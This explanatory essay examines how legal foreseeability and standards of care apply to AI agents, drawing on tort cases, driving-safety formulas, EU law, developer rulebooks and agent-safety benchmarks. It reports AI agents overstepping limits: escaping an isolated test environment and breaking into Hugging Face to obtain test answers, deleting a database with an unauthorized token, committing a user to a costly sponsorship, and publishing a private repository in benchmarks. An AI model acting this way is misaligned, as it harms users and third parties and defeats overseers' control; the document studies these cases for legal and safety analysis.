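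One objection is that this moves toward liability for any possible injury. If every injury from a malfunctioning agent counts as foreseeable, foreseeability excludes almost nothing at the duty stage. The legal scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating make a related objection to removing foreseeability from duty altogether. They argue that a duty to prevent unforeseeable injuries is unreasonably burdensome and unlikely to produce more precaution, since nobody can guard against something they can't anticipate.

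Abungu answers that foreseeability would still limit liability at the later stages. He adds that injured people have an interest in having their cases heard, and that developers might respond with general precautions, such as more transparent models. He responds to the worry that his proposal would discourage innovation by arguing that careful developers could still defend themselves.

This answer depends on how demanding the later stages are. If courts combined Abungu's duty test with Weil's broad test for proximate cause, breach would be the only stage that could protect a careful developer. Jurors would then have to compare the burden of a specific precaution with the risk as it looked before the harm. The experiments on hindsight give some reason to doubt that they would make this comparison well when someone has died.

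### Developer, deployer or user?

Several people may be able to foresee the same harm, so foreseeability alone doesn't determine how to divide the fault. *Acting with AI* illustrates this with a case the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. When Heyneman said he couldn't pay, the organizers threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

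Under the paper's approach, a court would search the agent's log for the step where the agent departed from what the user had authorized. The agent chose how to pursue Heyneman's goal, which the paper compares to hiring an independent contractor, whose methods are generally not the client's responsibility. The developer or deployer may be liable if nothing capped the agent's spending or made it ask for confirmation. Heyneman would share the fault if he had knowingly given the agent authority to make payments.

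The paper compares an agent that instead replaces the user's goal with a different one to an employee who abandons work for a private errand. The law generally doesn't hold the employer liable for harm the employee does on such an errand. For agents, the paper would make the developer strictly liable for a defective design, meaning liable without proof of carelessness. A court that treated the agent as a defective product could also apply two tests that Rane describes, considering whether the agent met consumers' expectations of safety or whether the developer could have used a reasonable alternative design.

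The legal scholar Noam Kolt also draws on agency law, which covers people who act on behalf of others, to analyze problems with AI agents such as excessive discretion and disloyalty. A central issue in agency law is whether someone stayed within their authority, which can be easier to decide than what they should have foreseen. A request for meetings didn't authorize a $31,000 purchase, even if the agent had good reason to think Heyneman could afford it. But a test of authority alone isn't enough to protect strangers, because a user can authorize something dangerous.

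### A reasonable person, professional or agent

Nobody can sue an AI agent, because it isn't a legal person. *Operational Agency* proposes that courts examine an agent's behavior as evidence about the people behind it. Courts would treat the agent's ability to predict results as a proxy for foresight, and its safety features as a proxy for a standard of care. The paper uses this evidence to trace human fault and doesn't propose giving the agent rights or duties.

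Rane would judge AI by at least the standard of a reasonable person in the same circumstances. The standard doesn't drop for a system known to be erratic, just as it doesn't for a foolish person. In *Vaughan v. Menlove*, an English case from 1837, a man built a haystack at the edge of his land. His neighbor repeatedly warned him that it might catch fire, but he said he would chance it. The haystack caught fire, and the neighbor's property burned. The court rejected the man's argument that he wasn't intelligent enough to have realized the danger.

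A reasonable person differs from an average one. The average person, in Rane's example, may occasionally text while driving. An agent that learned only to imitate typical behavior would therefore learn typical carelessness. What counts as reasonable also depends on place. A system built in the United States to spot poachers from the air might fail to distinguish them from farmers protecting their livestock at the edge of an African wildlife refuge.

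For skilled work, a reasonable professional is a better standard than an ordinary person. A person with no technical training might not realize that deleting something in a testing environment could affect live data, but a competent cloud engineer would check. Courts judge doctors and lawyers by what competent members of their profession would do, and it would be odd to expect less of an agent doing the same job. However, one agent may edit a database, interpret a contract and pay an invoice in the same afternoon, so the professional standard would have to change with each action.

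The "Reasonable Agent Standard" in *Acting with AI* replaces the imagined person with four design commitments. The agent must describe a high-risk action and get confirmation before taking it. An action is high-risk if it is irreversible, affects third parties, costs significant money or has legal consequences. The agent must disclose its sources and uncertainty when people may rely on its advice for an important decision. It must periodically check that it is still pursuing the user's goal. The developer or deployer must keep logs that nobody can secretly alter.

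A court can more easily check whether these features exist than decide what an agent should have foreseen. But their existence doesn't prove that they work. The paper acknowledges that users may get used to confirmation requests, and Anthropic's experiment with testers suggests that many users would approve a dangerous action anyway. For lower-risk choices, such as whether to reread a recipient's address, an agent still needs something like the judgment of a reasonable professional.

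### Must an agent that foresees more guard against more?

Human law gives some support to a higher standard. Under section 12 of the Third Restatement of Torts, courts take account of skills or knowledge beyond what most people have. An electrician who recognizes dangerous wiring can't excuse himself because most people wouldn't have noticed it. An agent that has read a cloud provider's full documentation is in a similar position. Selbst's account of foreseeability also supports a higher standard, because if the law excuses people for their limited minds, that excuse is weaker for software with fewer limits.

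An agent that foresees more hazards doesn't have to take precautions against all of them. Under the Hand formula, the agent's speed lowers the burden of searching and checking, but not the burden of interrupting people or declining the task. The agent should therefore run more automatic checks than a careful person would, but it doesn't necessarily need to ask more questions.

An agent may miss something that every employee knows, and judging it only by what it can foresee would excuse those mistakes. A sensible rule would hold the agent to at least the foresight of a competent person, and require extra care where it knows more or can easily find out more.

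A higher standard could lead developers to prefer agents that record fewer of their doubts. If an agent's log shows that it considered whether a volume held live data and then deleted the volume anyway, the log is damaging evidence. *Acting with AI* addresses part of this problem by treating missing or selective logs as evidence of a defective design, which could shift the burden of proof to whoever controlled the logs.

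### Whose tolerance for risk?

Two people can foresee the same harm, agree on its probability and still make different choices. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) imagine Nate and Kate choosing a restaurant. Both would enjoy a fashionable new place more than twice as much as a mediocre one, and both have a 50% chance of getting a table there. Nate takes the chance, and Kate books the mediocre place. An agent booking for either of them would need to know that person's attitude to risk as well as their taste in food.

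The standard theory of rational choice does not capture this difference, because it ranks options only by expected value. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare two coin flips. One pays 10 for heads and costs 1 for tails. The other pays 1,000,010 for heads and costs 1,000,001 for tails. Both have an expected value of 4.5, but few people would be indifferent between them.

Risk-weighted expected utility is one theory that can represent such caution. For a gamble with two outcomes, its value is

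worst + r(p) × (best − worst)

where p is the probability of the better outcome and r is a function that describes the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected value. If r(p) = p², the first coin flip is worth −1 + 0.25 × 11 = 1.75, so this person would rather have a certain payment of 3.

In the storage example, the choice of r can determine whether an agent asks the owner before deleting. After the $1 check, p is 99.98%, and the remaining risk of losing $20,000 counts as a cost of $4 with ordinary expected value, about $8 with r(p) = p², and about $16 with r(p) = p⁴. Checking and then deleting would therefore cost about $5, $9 or $17 in total, compared with $15 for asking the owner, so only the most cautious of these three agents would ask.

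Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two ways to choose an AI agent's attitude to risk. A "proxy agent" copies its user's attitude, as a personal assistant might. With an "off-the-shelf tool", the developer sets or tightly limits the attitude. Human agents vary in the same way. Lawyers act for their clients but have to follow professional rules, while assistants and their clients mostly settle the terms between themselves.

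The proxy model seems right when the user bears the loss, but not when the loss falls on other people, who may never have agreed to the risk. The defendant in *Vaughan v. Menlove* was willing to risk a fire, which then burned his neighbor's property. Users should therefore be free to make an agent more cautious than the standard of care requires, but not less cautious toward other people. Developers also have reason to set this limit, because a reckless agent can expose them to liability.

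### The lawsuits over the Hugging Face attack

Recent lawsuits against OpenAI concern the company's foresight rather than its agents'. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a supposedly isolated testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), California alleges that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test and that they had accessed five customer datasets. In August, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them from the internet.

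It is easy to imagine in advance that agents with hacking skills might break into somebody's computers. That kind of harm was foreseeable even if nobody expected the route to it, in which agents attacked another company to cheat on a test. Isolating agents from the internet is a precaution against break-ins, so OpenAI's attempt to isolate them suggests that it foresaw this kind of harm, much as the warning signs in *Dederer* showed that the road authority knew people might get hurt diving. The attempt doesn't establish that OpenAI should have expected the isolation to fail.

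California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The state alleges that OpenAI knew its models could be destructive and deceptive, and that it deliberately left out or removed safeguards during experiments. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later.

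If the state can prove that there were signs before the attack, they would be its best evidence of foreseeability, because they concern this testing environment. The state also relies on warnings about AI cyberattacks that OpenAI made over nearly a decade. These show that the company knew about the general danger, but they are weak evidence of whether its own controls were likely to fail. The complaint adds that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. An incident bears on what OpenAI should have foreseen in July only if the company knew, or should have known, about it before the attack.

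Although the complaint uses the language of negligence, its claims are for unfair competition and public nuisance. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the nuisance claim concerns interference with public rights. The state wants court orders to stop the alleged practices, penalties of $2,500 for each proven violation by each defendant, and the surrender of any resulting profits. A judge could decide these claims without ruling on the standard of care in negligence, though foreseeability might affect whether the judge considers a practice unfair.

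In response to the suit, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said it appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Associated Press). He said that since the attack, OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals. The first point doesn't help OpenAI much on foreseeability, because a reasonable lab would anticipate a challenge that every major lab has identified. The point could help on breach if OpenAI's precautions were as good as those of other careful developers, though matching an industry's custom isn't a complete defense.

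The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI cooperated. Pusateri said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. The state alleges that OpenAI obstructed the investigation by refusing to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

An earlier suit makes a claim that is harder to prove than foreseeability. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, sued OpenAI on 29 September 2026 under California's unfair competition and computer access laws. The suit alleges that employees or officers caused the unauthorized access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Foreseeability requires only that a reasonable company would have realized the risk, even if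 the defendant didn't. The nonprofit also cites a new California law that stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that their AI acted on its own. OpenAI says the suit has no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). The day before the nonprofit sued, Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing its technology further for now.

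In November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX companies. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, they allege that the developers know there is no reliable way to control their AI systems and prevent them from causing harm. This is a very broad form of general foreseeability. If a court applying negligence law treated that knowledge alone as proof of fault, every developer that deployed an agent would be at fault, however small the remaining risk and however careful its precautions.

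## How is foreseeability already written into rules for machines?

Courts usually decide whether a harm was foreseeable months or years after it happened, but a self-driving car's software has to decide many times a second which movements by other road users to prepare for. Engineers have therefore had to turn "reasonably foreseeable" into quantities that a computer can use.

### What a car may assume about other road users

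A pedestrian walking beside a road could jump in front of a car at any moment. Human drivers rely on their experience of what pedestrians do instead of planning for this. A driver who did plan for it would have to crawl past everyone on the sidewalk. This example comes from *Overview of P2846* (2022), which introduces a standard for automated driving by IEEE, an engineering association.

For a set of driving scenarios, the standard IEEE 2846-2022 requires a developer's safety model to include a minimum set of assumptions about the "reasonably foreseeable behaviors of other road users", according to IEEE's *VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety*. A progress report from IEEE (2021) lists the properties these assumptions cover, including speed, heading, braking and response time. When one car follows another, for example, the rear car's model needs to assume some limit on how hard the car ahead might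 brake.

The standard leaves the size of that limit to the developer. A companion document, described by IEEE (2024), offers methods for choosing the values, updating them as a situation develops and checking the results. Updating matters because whether a movement is reasonably foreseeable depends on the situation. An adult waiting at a bus stop is unlikely to run into the road, but a child chasing a ball might well.

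### A formula for a safe following distance

The best-known safety model of this kind is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving technology. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) presents RSS as a mathematical interpretation of the duty to take reasonable care.

A car in the middle of a busy highway can't stop the cars around it from swerving into it, and it could avoid such situations only by never leaving the parking lot. Absolute safety is therefore impossible, so the aim of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a car that never causes an accident and is careful enough to make up for other drivers' reasonable mistakes.

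Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also reject an interpretation that is too cautious to be useful, under which a car could change lanes only when the gap was so large that nobody else would have to adjust. In heavy traffic, such a car might wait forever, like the robots that froze in crowds.

RSS formalizes five common-sense rules, and the simplest is not to hit the car in front. The rear car has to keep at least this distance:

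d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)²/(2b₁) − v₂²/(2b₂)

If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero. The table defines the terms and gives values for an example at highway speed.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| v₁ | Speed of the rear car | 30 m/s |
| v₂ | Speed of the front car | 30 m/s |
| ρ | Response time of the rear car | 1 s |
| a | The most the rear car might accelerate during its response time | 2 m/s² |
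| b₁ | The least the rear car will brake after that | 4 m/s² |
| b₂ | The hardest the front car might brake | 8 m/s² |

The formula subtracts the front car's stopping distance from the rear car's. In the example, the front car brakes as hard as the model allows and stops after 30²/16 = 56.25 meters. The rear car takes a second to respond. In the worst case it accelerates during that second, so it travels 31 meters and reaches 32 m/s. It then needs another 32²/8 = 128 meters to stop, which makes 159 meters in total. The gap therefore has to be at least 159 − 56.25 = 102.75 meters.

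The safe gap grows to the full 159 meters if the rear car must also allow for the possibility that the car ahead will stop instantly, as if it had hit a wall, because the front car then travels no distance. If cars are 5 meters long, a lane at this speed can carry about 1,000 cars an hour with the smaller gap but only about 660 with the larger one. Guarding against one merely possible event would thus cut the road's capacity by about a third. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe this as treating every car ahead as if it were standing still, which they say doesn't allow a normal flow of traffic.

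When the gap becomes too small, the rear car must brake by at least b₁ once its response time is over, and keep braking until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following this rule never hits the car in front, provided that the car in front doesn't brake harder than b₂ or drive backward. The proof is by induction. If the gap is safe now, the required response prevents a collision until the gap is next safe or the car has stopped, and the argument then repeats from that moment. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms the result with a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof.

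The proof covers only drivers who behave as the model assumes. If the car ahead brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the safe gap rises from 103 meters to 114. A car that kept to 103 meters could then crash without having broken its rule.

### Foreseeability for drivers, probability for sensors

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose a formal rule partly because a probability threshold is hard to verify. They put the rate of fatal accidents at about one per million hours of human driving, and they expect society to want machines to be a thousand times safer. To show that a car has at most one fatal accident per billion hours, its developer would have to drive it about 30 billion miles, and would have to repeat the test after changing even one line of the planning software.

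But RSS does use a probability threshold for sensing errors, because a car can follow the distance formula perfectly and still crash if its sensors miss a truck. For these errors, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues keep the target of one fatality per billion hours and try to meet it with independent systems that are unlikely to fail together. For example, if two independent systems each fail in one hour out of about 32,000, both will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Developers can check a rate of one in 32,000 with a feasible amount of data, but they also have to show that the failures are independent, since something like heavy rain might blind both systems at once.

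This division makes sense because a developer can measure how often its own sensors fail, but it can't easily assign probabilities to a stranger's reactions to an unfamiliar robot car.

### Who should choose the assumptions?

Most of the difficulty in RSS is in choosing its parameters. Raising the rear car's assumed braking from 4 m/s² to 6 cuts the safe gap in the example from 103 meters to 60, which is the two-second gap many driving instructors recommend. The formula is equally valid with either value. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the parameters because the values determine what drivers are allowed to expect from one another.

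*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) calls the line between assertive and aggressive driving fundamentally social, since it depends on what a particular society accepts. A merge that drivers expect in one city might alarm drivers in another. Society has to choose where to draw the line, because mathematics can only make a car consistent with that choice.

One apparently objective method is to measure how hard people brake and pick a value that nearly all of them stay below. This turns reasonable foreseeability into a probability threshold. Suppose the value is 8 m/s² and one emergency stop in 1,000 (an invented figure) is harder. A fleet that encounters a million emergency stops will meet about 1,000 that its safety model ignores. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many of those stops lead to injuries and how much road space a larger gap between cars would take up. The Hand formula includes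 this comparison, but RSS and IEEE 2846 do not.

Manufacturers also have a conflict of interest, because they help to write technical standards and, if they have met a standard, will cite it after an accident as evidence of reasonable care. Jack Weast of Intel, which owned Mobileye, chaired the IEEE 2846 working group. A standard for cars has to be written with people who know how cars work, and Weast's role doesn't show that the standard's assumptions are lax. But courts have good reason to treat compliance as evidence of care and not as proof, as they do with an industry's customs.

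Even so, RSS has an advantage over an unwritten standard because anyone can read its assumed braking limit before an accident and argue that it is too low. Critics of a neural network trained to drive "carefully" may have no such number to dispute.

### The careful and competent driver

Regulators have mostly compared the machine with an imagined driver instead of choosing each assumption separately. UN Regulation No. 157, from 2020, prohibits systems that keep a car in its lane from causing any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Its guidance on dangerous traffic situations models what a competent and careful human driver could prevent. When another car cuts in, this driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognize the danger and 0.75 seconds more to start braking, then brakes at up to 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity. At 60 kilometers per hour, the driver's car travels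 about 19 meters before it starts braking. If this driver would have crashed, the guidance treats the collision as unpreventable.

This assigns the reasonable person a specific reaction time, which courts have never done. It also sets the benchmark at human ability, although a computer may respond faster. A system that could have stopped in time but didn't might pass the test because a person couldn't have stopped either. Negligence law would be stricter if it applied the principle that people with unusual skill or knowledge must use it.

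Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses nearly the same benchmark. It requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making authorized vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and at making roads safer than they would be without these vehicles. The phrase resembles the British definition of careless driving, which has courts consider what a competent and careful driver would have done, taking into account any special knowledge the accused had. Like the reasonable person, this driver is more careful than the average driver.

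The Act leaves open how to compare a machine with a careful human driver. One could count accidents per million miles, which resembles a probability threshold, or examine individual maneuvers, as a court does in a case of careless driving. An automated fleet that had half as many accidents as careful humans would pass the first test, but it could still fail the second if it occasionally hit a stationary fire engine that any careful human would have seen.

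### Foreseeable misuse in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies beyond driving. Its strictest general rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets credit. The provider of such a system, usually its developer, must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of using it as intended, and evaluate the risks that may arise under "reasonably foreseeable misuse".

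The Act defines such misuse as a use outside the system's intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behavior or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. Suppose a company sells an agent that suggests which applicants a manager should interview. Busy managers may start rejecting everyone the agent ranks low without reading the applications. The company can't simply blame its customers if it should have foreseen this misuse. The reference to other AI systems is important for agents because they increasingly receive requests from other agents instead of people.

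Misuse in this sense can happen without bad intentions, and not every possible misuse is foreseeable. For example, someone could use the rankings to pick a jury, but the company needn't plan for that.

The Act combines reasonable foreseeability with parts of the other approaches. It defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. Providers have to address only risks that they can reasonably reduce through design, development or information for users, so the difficulty of a precaution counts, as it does in negligence. They must also test their systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance. The Act doesn't set these thresholds, so a provider might foresee the right harms and then choose a threshold lenient enough for its product to pass.

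These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 delayed them until 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery and medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). Since August 2025, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had separate duties to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which the Act defines partly by reasonably foreseeable effects on health, safety and fundamental rights. An ordinary coding agent like the one at PocketOS probably wouldn't count as high-risk, so the duty to plan for foreseeable misuse wouldn't cover it even after 2027.

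### Foreseeable use in the new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software as a product. Someone injured by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

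Foreseeability still affects what counts as defective. Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use and the reasonably foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with it. For an agent, those other products might include a cloud provider's interface that deletes data immediately. According to the directive's preamble, foreseeable use includes misuse that isn't unreasonable in the circumstances, such as mistakes from a lack of concentration. Approving the fiftieth permission prompt without reading it seems to fit this description well.

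The directive is stricter about the product's own behavior. Courts must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after the sale, and the preamble states that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior should remain liable for the harm it causes. This weakens the developer's argument in Abungu's hospital case that nobody could have predicted the scheduling mistake. The patient's family would have to show that the agent was defective and that the defect caused the death, but not that a reasonable developer would have foreseen how the agent would fail.

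A manufacturer can usually escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time wasn't advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. It can't rely on this defense just because a reasonable competitor would have missed the same problem.

The directive also lets people claim only for injuries, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and the destruction of data that they don't use professionally. A family might therefore have a claim if its agent deleted the family's photographs, but PocketOS would not have had one for the loss of its booking records.

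### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

Developers of general-purpose agents have no equivalent of the following-distance formula, since an agent may edit a database one minute and answer a customer the next. Instead, they describe the behavior they want in long documents, which they use in training. These documents are standards of conduct for the agent, not rules about liability.

Anthropic published its constitution for Claude in January 2026. According to its announcement, Claude should handle potential harm by using nuanced reasoning to weigh the values at stake, but must also follow a short list of "hard constraints", such as never giving significant help with a biological weapons attack.

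Under its constitution, Claude should weigh the benefits of helping against factors such as how probable, severe and reversible the harm would be and how many people it would affect. This is close to the balancing in negligence law. The constitution also rejects caution based on the mere possibility of harm, listing the refusal of reasonable requests because of unlikely harms among the typical failures of an over-cautious model.

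Claude should imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given request and choose the best policy for responding to all of them. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer, while others are fine to answer even if most senders have bad intentions. The probability of misuse that justifies refusal therefore falls as the potential harm grows, although there is no schedule of thresholds like the one in aviation.

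Imagining all the senders of a request also helps a model account for small risks that add up. If a million people send a request and each has a one-in-a-million chance of being dangerous, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of them is. A model that assessed each sender separately would treat the danger as negligible every time.

The hard constraints work differently, because no benefit can justify breaking them. They apply only in clear cases, where Claude would knowingly do the prohibited thing or thinks it quite likely that it would, and not whenever a violation is merely possible. Without this limit, they would forbid nearly all teaching of biology, since almost any of it could help somebody build a weapon. The rules don't define "quite likely" with a number, and in less certain cases Claude weighs harms and benefits as usual.

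For professional work, Claude should ask what a highly ethical, conscientious and effective professional would do in its position, then adjust for the ways it differs from a person. This is negligence law's reasonable professional test with a higher standard. An exemplary engineer may take precautions that a competent one could omit without being at fault. A company can sensibly train an agent to a higher standard than the law would require, but a court shouldn't find the agent careless just because it was less than exemplary.

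Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should avoid delays from waiting for people on long tasks where it can, for instance by making its choices clear and reversible and continuing to work in the meantime. It should be especially careful just before a destructive action, when pausing for confirmation is usually most worthwhile. Claude Opus 4.6, the model that deleted the PocketOS database, came out after Anthropic had published the constitution, so a good rule in a training document is weak evidence that the agent will follow it.

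The constitution also sets a higher standard for harm Claude does directly than for harm other people do with its help, and for actions nobody requested than for requested ones. MacAskill and Mogensen show how giving extra weight to doing harm could lead to paralysis. Claude mostly avoids this because it is allowed to disregard remote and unlikely effects, such as the distant consequences of renaming a file.

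### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company reorganized around five values on 29 October 2026 (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One value is minimizing harm, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the "foreseeable consequences" of the model's actions. This is the language of negligence law, but a document for training a model doesn't incorporate the court decisions that give the phrase its meaning.

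OpenAI added its main principles for agents to its Model Spec in September 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The October version of the *Model Spec* (2025) sets them out in detail. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice, with some changes that matter for agents.

Under the 2025 version, an agent must work within a scope it shares with the user. The scope covers which smaller goals the agent may pursue, what side effects are acceptable, and when it must stop and ask. In one example, an agent asked to book a business trip to London proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline, then waits for the user to agree before booking anything. A limit like this would have stopped the agent that committed its user to a $31,000 sponsorship in Davos.

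An agent may not leave its scope even if doing so seems to be in the user's best interest. This rule follows none of the three standards, because it depends on authority instead of risk. Nobody had authorized the PocketOS agent to use an access token from an unrelated file, so it should have stopped before using it. It would then have had no reason to estimate what the storage volume contained.

Within the scope, the standard is mostly cost-benefit reasoning. When a user's goals are unclear, the agent should minimize "expected irreversible costs that could arise from a misunderstanding". This resembles the Hand formula, but it counts only irreversible losses. The agent should also prefer reversible methods, back up data before irreversible steps, and keep its actions proportionate to the goal.

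Other passages use a different standard. If the agent remains uncertain about the user's preferences, its assumptions should be acceptable "across plausible scenarios", and it should avoid "significant unapproved risks". Taken literally, the first phrase requires an action that is acceptable in every plausible case, which is like maximin with the far-fetched cases removed. The second implies a threshold, but OpenAI gives no number for "significant". If an agent has a 2% chance of misunderstanding an instruction, it might go ahead under a rule that minimizes expected costs, but stop under a rule that covers every plausible scenario.

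The 2025 version also has a rule against being swayed by dramatic threats. If the agent reads in an email or another untrusted source that thousands of people will die unless it breaks its instructions, it shouldn't let this change how it interprets them. This resolves Pascal's mugging because the agent considers the source of the threat and doesn't have to estimate its probability, so the sender gains nothing by adding more deaths.

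The 2025 version of OpenAI's rules warns about confirmation fatigue. If an agent's scope is so narrow that it keeps requesting approval for trivial actions, users could learn to approve everything. Yet the rules also tell the model to "default to inaction" when two of their highest-level principles conflict. That is usually safe for a chatbot, but an agent in the middle of moving a database may do more damage by stopping than by finishing.

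### Two changes in the 2026 version

In the 2025 version, neither users nor developers could override the section on controlling side effects. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI has moved it to a level where a user can override it explicitly. This may make little practical difference, since users could already approve particular side effects. But the change leaves unclear how the agent should treat people other than the user. A user who says "don't worry about side effects" can accept a risk to their own files, but not to a customer's records on the same server. The general duty to minimize harm still protects the customer, though less specifically than the old rule did.

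The model must also treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise, even when the situation looks like a simulation or a test. Users can't override this rule. This passage comes closest to possibilistic caution, because the agent must act on the possibility that it is in the real world, however improbable it thinks that is.

In the storage example, checking a volume costs $1 and removes an expected loss of $96. An agent that was 99% sure it was in a test might divide that benefit by 100, get 96 cents, and skip the check. Under OpenAI's rule, it still has to check. This seems right, because models take so many tests that they could easily mistake real work for another test, and because developers learn little from a test if the agent behaves differently in it. Mowshowitz objects only that the rule should cover all effects, not just side effects.

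Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples are too easy. An example in which several principles support the same answer doesn't teach a model or a reader what to do when principles conflict. This is a serious weakness for a standard based on foreseeability, because courts worked out what "reasonably foreseeable" means through hard cases such as *Hughes* and *Doughty*. A model given only obvious cases will have to guess where the boundary is.

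### Comparing the two documents

The table summarizes the main passages. The wording on reversibility and asking first in the OpenAI column comes from the 2025 version.

| Issue | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec | Closest standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | Discount unlikely harms, except when the harm would be extreme | Consider foreseeable consequences | Reasonable foreseeability, plus a sliding threshold at Anthropic |
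| Severity | Weigh it, with a few absolute prohibitions | Weigh it, within firm safety boundaries | Negligence balancing, except for the prohibitions |
| Reversibility | Take special care before destructive actions | Minimize expected irreversible costs | Hand formula |
| Side effects | Do what a conscientious professional would do | Limit them, and treat them as real even in an apparent test | Reasonable foreseeability, plus possibilistic caution about tests |
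| Asking first | Ask before destructive actions, otherwise keep working | Ask before leaving the scope, or when a costly action is unclear | Reasonable foreseeability, plus limits on authority |

It is reasonable to use absolute rules for weapons and cost-benefit reasoning for file deletions, and aviation and RSS also mix standards. Mixing becomes a problem when two standards apply to the same action and the document has no rule for which takes priority. Neither company specifies how unlikely a harm must be before an agent may ignore it, so two careful readers could disagree about whether an agent should have asked.

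An agent following either document would clearly make the $1 check on the forty storage volumes. The documents are less clear about the $15 question, but one of OpenAI's examples suggests a cheaper way to ask. A user tells an agent to clean up an email account by unsubscribing from newsletters and deleting old promotions. The agent offers to show the user a list of the newsletters first, and to archive the promotions instead of deleting them. It asks once about the whole job rather than about each message.

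The agent with forty volumes could do the same if one administrator knew what they all contained. After the checks, the expected loss from all forty is $160, so a single $15 question about the whole list would be worth asking if the administrator caught more than about 9% of the remaining mistakes.

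## How could each standard be specified and audited in agent evaluations?

A developer that tells an agent to take special care before destructive actions still has to test whether it does. Developers usually give the agent tasks in an isolated copy of a computer system and record what it damages. The test's designers must decide which actions count as failures, and that decision amounts to choosing a standard of care, even if they never call it that.

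### From simulated tools to ordinary office work

In ToolEmu (Ruan et al., 2024), a language model simulated the tools, so an agent could appear to send an email or move money without any real effect. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that even the safest agent failed 23.9% of the time, and that validation confirmed 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu identified to be real-world risks. Nearly a third of the failures were not confirmed, which is a reason to have people check any automatically generated list of hazards.

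OS-Harm followed in 2025 and used a working desktop computer instead of simulated tools. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) describes it as covering deliberate misuse by the user, instructions planted by attackers, and misbehavior by the model. OS-Harm's definition of harm, which *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) adopts, includes any action that violates typical usage policies or compromises security, privacy or data integrity.

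*OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni et al., 2025) tested agents on 356 tasks with real command lines, files and browsers. A script checked the final state of the system for damage, and an AI grader read the record of each run for attempts at harm. In one task, several models made a private code repository public because a fired employee asked them to. The grader judged that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved unsafely in 49% of the tasks where it reached the danger, and o3-mini in 73%. These models are old, and they often failed before reaching the danger.

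Much of the work in 2026 concerns harm that nobody intends during ordinary tasks. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan created 45 new tasks from 40 desktop tasks by keeping the instructions and changing only the surroundings. For example, a user wants to clear their YouTube history, but the browser now also holds history from other sites that the agent should leave alone. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 62.2% of the new tasks safely and completed the other 37.8% but violated a safety condition.

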